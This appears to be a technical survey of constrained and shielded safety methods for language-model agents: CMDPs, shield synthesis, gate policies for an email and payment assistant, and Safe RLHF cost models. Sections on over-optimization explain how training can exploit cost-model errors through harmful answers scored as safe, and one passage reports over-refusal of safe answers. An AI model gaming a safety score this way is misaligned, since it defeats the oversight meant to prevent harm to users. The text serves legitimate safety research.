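# Constrained and shielded safety methods for language-model agents

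## Constraints, shields and language-model agents: the basic ideas

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that must stay within limits while they learn by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. It can therefore learn a harmful action if that action earns a high reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) groups the remedies into three types: reshaping the reward, adding a separate cost and constraining it, and blocking unsafe actions at run time with a component called a shield. Since 2023, researchers have applied constraints and shields to language models, the neural networks that generate text, and to assistants built on them that send email or move money. Most of the theory, though, comes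 from work on robots, circuits and grid worlds, where people can write down the states and actions.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$ with a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A(s)$ for each state, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each situation. Each step earns a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to maximize

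$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

the expected discounted reward over all the runs that the policy can produce.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to each step, the cost $C(s,a)$, with its own discount factor $\gamma_c$ and a limit $d$. In the formulation of Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem becomes

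$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

One could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. But then somebody has to guess the exchange rate between usefulness and harm in advance, and a wrong guess yields a policy that is either reckless or useless. With a limit, the designer states how much harm is tolerable and leaves the exchange rate to the algorithm. That exchange rate is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which turns the constrained problem into a single objective:

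$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, then measures the cost and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.02, the measured cost is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 10. The multiplier rises by 0.3, and harm weighs more in the next round. If the cost then drops to 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.1. It never goes below zero, because a negative weight would pay the policy for doing harm.

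Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly, but Goodall and colleagues say it becomes impractical somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states, which is one reason Lagrange multiplier methods are popular. They also note that the results of these methods depend heavily on the starting value and learning rate of the multiplier $\lambda$, and that the policy often violates the constraint during training as the updates swing from one side of the limit to the other. Whether these methods can recover the best permitted policy depends on strong duality, the property that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same best value.

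Discounting also lets a policy meet the limit by delaying violations. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a violation of cost 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total.

### Saying exactly what is allowed

A single cost figure also blurs what a requirement such as "never collide" means. The alternative is a specification, a precise statement of which sequences of steps are allowed. Researchers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time:

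- **Always**, $G\,p$: the condition $p$ holds at every step from now on.
- **Eventually**, $F\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- **Weak until**, $p\,W\,q$: $p$ holds at every step before $q$ first holds, and if $q$ never comes, $p$ holds forever.

The rule that an assistant makes no payment before the user approves can be written $\neg pay\ W\ approve$. An assistant that never pays satisfies this rule even if the user never approves. The ordinary "until", written $U$, would also require the user to approve eventually, which no assistant can guarantee.

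This difference reflects the most important division among specifications, between safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens. Formally, every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning is enough to show a violation, because the good thing may still happen later. In a small Pac-Man game used by Goodall and colleagues, $G\,\neg ghost$ (never touch the ghost) is a safety property and $F\,food$ (eventually reach the food) is a liveness property. Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes", an example from Könighofer and colleagues, is a safety property because if the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, nothing it does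 later can undo the violation.

Safety properties suit run-time enforcement because a monitor needs only the past to detect a violation. Every formula in the safety fragment of the logic has a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states, that reads the steps one by one and raises an alarm exactly on the bad prefixes. Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, so a monitor cannot detect a violation this way. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", or $G(pay \to F\,confirm)$. A component that decides before each action cannot enforce this. If it allows the payment, it cannot reverse it when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops an assistant that would have confirmed it.

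### How to compute a shield

An agent's history is enough to detect a violation, but it may not be enough to prevent one. For example, a car heading for a cliff breaks no rule until it goes over, when it is too late to brake. Shields address this problem by checking where an action could lead.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, posed the problem for reactive systems, such as hardware controllers, which respond continuously to inputs. Their practical argument for the idea was that even a complicated system tends to have only a few critical properties, and that these are fairly easy to specify. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, then applied shields to learning agents.

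1. The designer writes a safety specification, and an algorithm translates it into an automaton.
2. The designer supplies a finite model of the environment. It may be coarse, and it needs no probabilities, but it must include every behaviour that the real environment can show.
3. The algorithm combines the two into a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent, who stands for everything outside the agent's control, picks any outcome that the model permits. The agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state.
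4. The algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with the unsafe states as its set of dangerous states, adds every state in which each available action has some possible outcome inside the set, and repeats until nothing changes. The states left over form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the opponent does.
5. In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly those actions whose every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

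The cliff example can be modeled with five states. The car can drive or brake, but the edge is icy, so braking there may fail.

| State | Outcome of driving | Outcome of braking | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Near | Parked | Both actions |
| Near | Edge | Parked | Braking only |
| Edge | Fallen | Parked or Fallen | Nothing: a dangerous state |
| Parked | Parked | Parked | Both actions |
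| Fallen | – | – | Nothing: the unsafe state |

The backward search begins with Fallen. On its first pass it adds Edge, because driving from there leads to Fallen and braking may too. On the next pass it leaves out Near, because braking there always leads to Parked. No more states are added, so the winning region is Far, Near and Parked. The shield therefore blocks driving in Near, although the move to Edge violates nothing by itself. A filter that checked only whether the next state was Fallen would permit that move, leaving the agent at Edge with no safe action.

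Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example of the same kind. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. The combined game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a threshold not written in the specification, because three seconds of inflow could then bring the tank to its limit.

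A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (a pre-shield), or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe (a post-shield). A post-shield works even with a finished policy that won't be retrained, but a policy trained with one may never unlearn its unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds are correct, meaning that no violation occurs, and minimally interfering, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

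All of this holds relative to the model. If the real environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts the play as won by the agent, and the proof no longer applies. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition for the whole field: a shield cannot prevent harm that depends on an aspect of the world missing from its model. They report shields for environments with billions of states, so size alone is not always the obstacle. It is a different problem to write a finite model of everything that a website, a colleague or a file system might return to a text-producing agent.

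### Three strengths of guarantee

"Safe" can mean at least three things in this literature, and the road model shows how they differ. Suppose braking on the ice fails one time in ten.

The classical shield keeps the car away from Edge **on every run** that the model permits, however unlikely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar constraint on costs, which requires the accumulated cost of a run to stay within the limit with probability one.

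**With a stated probability.** A run must satisfy the specification with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the car may drive to Edge once and brake there. This is often the only realistic option, because sensors and brakes sometimes fail, and a worst-case model that includes those failures would rule out nearly everything.

The CMDP limits expected cost, which can hide large differences between runs. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 100 in the next has an average cost of 1, the same as a policy with a cost of 1 in every run, so a limit of 1 allows both.

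With the right cost function, the average cost equals the probability of a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) assigns a cost of 1 on entry to an unsafe state that a run can enter only once. The total cost of a run is then 0 or 1, so its undiscounted expectation is the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the cost instead counts every unsafe step, a suitable limit on the cumulative cost implies a limit on the probability of any violation, but the two limits are not equivalent. For example, a policy that fails in 1 percent of runs but stays in the unsafe region for 50 steps each time averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, so it meets a 1 percent limit on probability but exceeds a limit of 0.01 on the expected count.

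Probabilistic shields lose some of the classical guarantees. A common design allows an action if the risk of a violation does not exceed a threshold, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step problem with a threshold of 0.1, in which one of the two actions carries a risk of 0.1 each time. The shield permits that action at every step because the agent could still be careful from then on. An agent that takes it four times runs a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34 percent.

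Remembering past risks helps a shield, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the probability of harm within a limit for all policies and leave alone every policy that already meets that limit. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a ruinous one, under a limit of 50 percent. A policy that picks the ruinous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is. But a shield that permits the ruinous action in both rooms also permits a policy that picks it in both and always causes harm. The shield therefore has to block the ruinous action in at least one room, which also blocks a policy that met the limit.

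### A language model as a policy

To apply any of this to a language model, one has to decide what counts as an action. There are three common answers.

At the finest level the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the transition is trivial, since it just appends the token. At the level of the whole response, the prompt $x$ is the state, the complete answer $y$ is one action, and the episode ends there. The two descriptions fit together, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

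$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At the coarsest level, an action is a tool call, a structured request to run a function with certain arguments, such as a bank transfer with a recipient and an amount. The model now has an environment in the full sense, because each call returns a result that affects what the model proposes next. For example, the bank executes or refuses the transfer, and a web page returns text that a stranger wrote.

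An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model proposes a tool call, ordinary software executes it and appends the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A gate is any component that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed call before execution. A shield in the classical sense is a gate that uses a specification and a model of the environment, which a filter need not have.

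What a safety method can act on depends on the level at which it operates. A rule on tokens can restrict the recipient field of an email to addresses on a list. A score for whole responses can assess the tone and content of the finished message, which can't be judged from any single token. Neither is well suited to tracking earlier payments, such as 450 euros sent to the same recipient that morning, but a gate on tool calls can keep a running total.

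### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray uses one example throughout, and it is a convenient test for every method in this field. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, under three policies:

- **P1:** never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **P2:** never let the total transferred to any one recipient in a day exceed a cap $c$.
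- **P3:** after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

All three are safety properties, since an email or a transfer that breaks them is a finite event that nobody can undo. P3 is the formula $G(revoke \to G\,\neg send)$, and its monitor needs one bit of memory. P2 needs arithmetic, so the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day and allows a transfer of $v$ only if the total plus $v$ is at most $c$. With a cap of 500 euros, the gate allows transfers of 300 and 150 euros to the same person on the same day but blocks a further 100. The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot influence.

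Unlike the car at the cliff, the assistant can always refuse to act. Ray models a blocked call as a step without external effect, so blocking never creates a violation, and a gate for P2 or P3 needs no backward search. This depends on the tools. If the email tool could also schedule messages for the next day, a message scheduled before the user revoked access could go out afterwards. The gate would then have to look ahead, as the shield on the road does, and block the scheduling of any message it could not be certain of cancelling.

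P1 is the hardest of the three rules to enforce, though it looks the simplest. Checking the recipient against a list is easy, but there is no exact test for whether a text contains personal data, because that depends on what the text means. In practice, the text is classified by a judge, a learned model that can be wrong. If the judge misses a home address, a gate that applies P1 correctly to the judge's output will still send the email.

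## Learning a model of harm from human labels

Personal data is one case of a general difficulty with text. Nobody can write down a function that separates harmful text from harmless text. A robot's designer can define the cost directly, for example as 1 for every collision. For a language model, people have to read answers and label the harmful ones, and a second model, called the cost model, has to generalize from those labels to answers that nobody has read. The constraint limits the cost model's output.

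The usual way to adapt a language model to human wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a cost model alongside the reward model, and they describe their work as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning.

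### What the annotators do

The annotators first read a question and one answer and check the answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. They label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Then they rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. With only one ranking, each annotator would have to decide individually how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

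To test whether separating helpfulness from safety matters, the team also collected a single overall preference on answers from the first round of training. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time on the single preference, against 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. In spot checks, the researchers' approval rate for the annotators' work fell from at least 90 percent with separate preferences to below 80 percent with a single one. The gain in agreement is modest, given that two annotators choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs.

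The same group released its data separately as *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which has about 334,000 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was 81.68 percent on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.39 percent on which of two answers was more helpful and 60.91 percent on which was less harmful. The separate rankings were about as inconsistent as the single ranking in the Safe RLHF test, so ranking the two criteria separately doesn't guarantee better agreement. Ji and colleagues list as a limitation that the roughly 70 annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds, so models trained on these labels learn that group's idea of harm.

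Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) followed with *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset of 265,000 pairs with 19 harm categories and three severity levels, labelled jointly by humans and AI to make it more consistent. They trained three language models on separate preferences with a cost constraint, and again on a single preference without one. With the constraint, the models beat their untrained versions on harmlessness in 86.5, 94.0 and 92.5 percent of comparisons; without it, they did so in 86.1, 88.6 and 86.8 percent. The corresponding figures in BeaverTails (2023) were 83 and 69 percent. Separating the preferences therefore seems to help less when the labels are cleaner, although both experiments changed the labels and the training method together.

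### From labels to a score

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to $\sigma(R(y_w,x) - R(y_l,x))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices.

The cost model $C_\psi$, where $\psi$ stands for its trainable parameters, starts from the same idea, except that $y_w$ is now the *more harmful* answer of the pair. Each answer also carries its safety label as a sign, $s = +1$ for harmful and $s = -1$ for harmless. The loss is

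$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C_\psi(y_w,x) - C_\psi(y_l,x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w C_\psi(y_w,x)) + \log \sigma(s_l C_\psi(y_l,x))\big].$$

The first expectation depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. Rankings alone therefore cannot determine which score marks the start of harm. The second expectation uses the harm labels to set that threshold. For example, if a harmful answer scores 2 and a harmless one scores −1, the ranking term is 0.05 and the two label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a loss of 0.49. If both scores rise by 3, the ranking term is still 0.05, but the harmless answer now scores 2, so its label term rises to 2.13 and the loss rises to 2.18.

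Dai and colleagues explain the label terms with an imagined answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. Labeling an answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C_\psi(y,x) - 0)$ under the Bradley–Terry model. This probability is 88 percent for an answer with a cost of 2 and 12 percent for one with a cost of −2.

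A classifier's output can also serve as the cost, without rankings. Ji and colleagues tried this for BeaverTails with 14 classifiers, one per harm category, and used either the mean or the highest of their probabilities as the cost. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model trained on the mean beat the starting model on harmlessness in 59 percent of comparisons, and the model trained on the highest probability did so in 65 percent. The figure was 83 percent for the model trained with a cost model that used rankings. Ji and colleagues suggest that the mean did worse because the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor measure of how bad it is.

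### How often the score is right

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, and a unified one on balanced data from all of them. These are 2023 results for models with seven billion parameters, measured on held-out data:

| Cost model | Correct ranking of a pair | Correct side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
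| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The annotators agreed with one another no more than 70 percent of the time, so the labels leave little room to improve on a ranking accuracy of 70 percent. The second column matters more for a constraint, and it shows that the unified model puts about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero. That figure combines safe answers given a positive cost, which make the assistant less useful, with harmful answers given a negative cost, which the constraint fails to catch. Accuracy dropped after round 1, when the team added red-teaming prompts, which are deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. By then the language model producing the answers had also learned to avoid the obvious cases, so the remaining ones were probably harder to classify.

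Later classifiers do better on their own test sets. Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model, a filter separate from the cost model, on the PKU-SafeRLHF labels. It reaches 93 percent accuracy, finding 94 percent of unsafe pairs and wrongly flagging 7.65 percent of safe ones. They also asked people to grade answers for safety, and found that the cost model's score crosses zero between the same grades where the annotators separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

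Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) are much more critical of the 2023 cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, where they argue that it reacts to words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The cost model assigns 0.80, on the unsafe side, to the answer that you cannot do it realistically without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. They replace the model with a plain classifier trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. They applied both cost models to two language models' answers to 1,000 prompts and had human experts check the answers that passed.

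| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Harmful among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Dai and colleagues | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Dai and colleagues | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

Pandit and colleagues claim about 92 percent agreement with human judgment. That seems to be the share of passed answers that the experts also found safe, and on this measure the older model does slightly better. The main difference is how often the models reject safe answers. In the first sample, the experts confirmed that 714 of the answers the new model passed were safe. The old model passed only 86 safe answers, so it rejected at least 628 safe ones. On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful questions with harmless ones containing alarming words,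 the old model correctly judged 32 of the Safe RLHF answers and the new one 412. This is hard to reconcile with the 86 percent that Dai and colleagues measured. Different prompts explain some of the gap, and the later tests come from the developers of the rival model. Still, changing only the cost model raised the share of answers that humans judged safe from 64.0 to 75.3 percent.

Their theoretical objection is weaker. They argue that rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero, which would classify it as unsafe, merely because it is slightly worse than another safe answer. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and with five answers per prompt the best-fitting cost for the other is about +0.1. But they count each safety label once while counting every comparison, whereas the loss of Dai and colleagues includes both answers' labels in every pair. With that count, the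 best-fitting cost in the same example is −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero, so the answer is still classified as safe.

### The limit applies to the score

In a classical CMDP the cost function is part of the problem, so a policy that meets the limit has done what the designer asked. In Safe RLHF the designer wants to limit harm, but the constraint reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[C_\psi(y,x)\big] + d \le 0,$$

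where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Even a perfect solution of this problem limits only the average score. Newer methods share this feature. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, moves the trade-off from training to the moment of generation, and its limit still applies to a learned cost.

A stricter limit might compensate for the cost model's errors if they stayed as rare as they were on the test set, but training shifts the language model towards harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. By the BeaverTails guidelines, for example, accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful. The cost model usually gives such an answer a high cost. If it mistakenly scores one below zero, the constraint doesn't penalise the answer, and training reinforces it because the reward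 model scores it highly.

How far would the language model have to move to exploit them? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the language model before this training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. RLHF normally subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the reference model.

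Suppose that 1 percent of the reference model's answers to a prompt are harmful but have a measured cost below zero. A policy that gives only these answers, in their original proportions, is always harmful, yet its measured cost is still below zero. It makes each of these answers 100 times as likely, so the logarithm is $\ln 100$ for every answer, and the divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, or 0.023 nats per token for a 200-token answer.

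Partial shifts need much less. To raise the share of such answers from $p$ to $q$, a policy needs a divergence of at least

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

From 1 to 10 percent this is 0.14 nats, and from 1 to 50 percent it is 1.61.

This worst case assumes that the reward model scores the misjudged answers above all others and that training leads the model to produce them. In practice, much of the divergence may come from changes in tone, length and format, and a model can move 4.6 nats from the reference model without becoming more harmful. The calculation shows only that staying close to the reference model doesn't by itself rule out the bad outcome.

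In best-of-$N$ sampling, for example, the system draws $N$ answers from the reference model and returns the one with the best score. Pandit and colleagues bound the resulting divergence by $\ln N$, so $N = 100$ again allows at most 4.6 nats. If 1 percent of answers are harmful but have a cost below zero, the chance of drawing at least one of them in 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. Whether the system returns it depends on the reward model.

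The expert verdicts in the table above give a rough idea of realistic shares. The 2023 cost model passed 8 and 13 harmful answers per thousand, which corresponds to 4.8 and 4.3 nats. The newer one passed 72 and 56, or 2.6 and 2.9 nats. By this measure, the newer cost model leaves more room for exploitation because it lets many more answers through. It is also far more usable, since a cost model that rejects nearly everything leaves little to optimize.

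### Over-optimized scores

Researchers have studied the same effect mostly in reward models, where they call it over-optimization. The learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stops improving or gets worse. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues designed a synthetic test in 2023. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this test and builds on it. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment and labels the data for a smaller proxy model. The experimenters then optimize a policy against the proxy and use the gold model to measure the true quality. Over-optimization persisted, though larger proxies and more training data reduced it. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports that aggressive optimization against an imperfect score lowers true quality once the KL divergence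 is large, and that best-of-$N$ sampling has the same weakness after training has ended.

These experiments concern scores for general quality, so they bear on cost models only by analogy. A constraint removes one source of the problem, because the training algorithm lowers the weight on cost once the average cost is below the limit, and so stops pushing the cost score down further. But training still pushes the reward up, which favours harmful answers that the cost model scores low. Dai and colleagues had some protection because they collected new labels on the latest model's answers before each round and retrained the cost model. After three rounds, human annotators as well as the cost model found far fewer harmful answers, so the worst case did not occur on their evaluation prompts.

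Another response is to trust a score only within the range where it tracks true quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards composed of several models, each covering a different aspect of the text. Each component has a threshold beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer, and these thresholds shift when the components are correlated. The method therefore treats the thresholds as constraints and uses Lagrange multipliers to weight the components. Training raises each score to its threshold and holds it there. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that finds the thresholds during a single training run rather than in separate runs.

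Applying the same idea to Safe RLHF would cap the reward as well as the cost, which would weaken the incentive to look for misjudged answers but would not correct the misjudgments. It would also require a way to set the thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method as a baseline with a single reward model, and finds the threshold by training policies without a KL penalty and plotting their results against a gold model. It also changes how the multiplier is bounded, because the original version reacted too slowly and kept the weight high long after the policy had met the constraint. The gold model is available at every step in a synthetic test, but with real harm the only equivalent is people who keep labelling the model's newest answers while it trains.

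## Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Once the reward and cost models are built, the language model has to learn from both. Dai and colleagues start from the constraint that no response may have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot practically ensure this for every possible response, so they use a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost instead. Most later methods also limit the average cost, but try to make training simpler or less compute-intensive.

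### One pass through the training loop

Safe RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. The current model $\pi_\theta$ first generates two answers to each prompt in a batch, at a high sampling temperature so that they differ.

The reward and cost models then score the finished answers. Each score counts at the last token, so the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$ are zero at every earlier token. The algorithm applies the usual KL penalty token by token, as a charge for the change in log-probability, and splits it equally between reward and cost:

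$$\hat r_t = r_t - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\beta$, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the strength of the charge.

From these numbers the algorithm estimates two advantages for each token, $\hat A^r_t$ and $\hat A^c_t$. They express how much more reward, and how much more cost, followed the token than one would have expected at that point. The reward advantages go into the standard PPO loss,

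$$\mathcal L_R = -\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A^r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^r_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at sampling time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss stops paying for a change once the probability has moved 10 percent in the favoured direction. The cost loss $\mathcal L_C$ has the same form with $\hat A^c_t$, and the policy update combines the two:

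$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal L_R - \lambda\,\mathcal L_C\big] - \eta\,\kappa\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathrm{PTX}}.$$

The last term, with weight $\kappa$, continues ordinary training on instruction examples. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from producing huge steps. With $\lambda = 3$, the reward has a weight of one quarter and the cost has a weight of three quarters.

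These formulas have two side effects. The penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps its weight of $\beta/2$ after the division, while reward and cost shrink, so a higher multiplier also keeps the model closer to the reference. And because $\mathcal L_C$ enters with a minus sign, clipping no longer limits updates on the cost side, so the published loss keeps lowering a costly token's probability however far it has already fallen.

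The multiplier moves last. The algorithm keeps a moving average $\bar C$ of the cost scores and sets

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C + d).$$

Updating $\ln\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ keeps the multiplier positive. The average cost had to stay below 0 in the first training round and below −3 in the second and third, where $d$ was therefore 3 and the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the cost meets the first limit but exceeds the stricter one by 2, so under the stricter limit $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.08 and $\lambda$ by about 8 percent. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same violation raises $\lambda$ by only 0.8 percent. A multiplier that has become small while costs stayed within the limit for a long time is therefore slow to recover when they climb again.

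### Where the multiplier settles

For a fixed multiplier, one can write down the policy that training is trying to reach. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it for the objective "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence":

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,u_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad u_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y).$$

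The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with reward and shrinks with cost, and $Z_\lambda(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference model. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, their costs are 1, −0.5 and −1, and $\beta$ is 1.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward | Expected cost |
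|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −0.23 |

The reference model has an expected cost of −0.17, so it meets a limit of zero before any training. Training for reward alone breaks the limit because it favours the harmful answer, A. With the constraint, the multiplier settles near 0.66, or about 0.69 if the drift penalty is scaled as in Safe RLHF. A weight of 1 is too high, because it lowers the expected reward to 1.00, the same as the reference model's. At the solution, A still appears four times in ten, since the limit applies only to the average cost.

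### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty limited drift within a round but not over all three. Annotators labeled 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful, so it did not become safe simply by refusing. Human judges rated it 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 percent of direct comparisons.

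It is unclear how much of this is due to the multiplier, because the three rounds also brought new attack prompts, new labels and retrained scoring models, and no control went through the same changes without a constraint. The closest test replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. When GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B, the two lowest and three highest weights had improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

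This result is slightly puzzling, because a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same closed-form optimum. In the example above, fixing the weight at 0.66 from the start would give the same probabilities. The adaptive multiplier may have done better because the best weight fell between two of the seven values, or because changing the weight during training helps PPO reach the optimum. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the multiplier removed the need to search for a good weight, which otherwise takes a full training run per guess.

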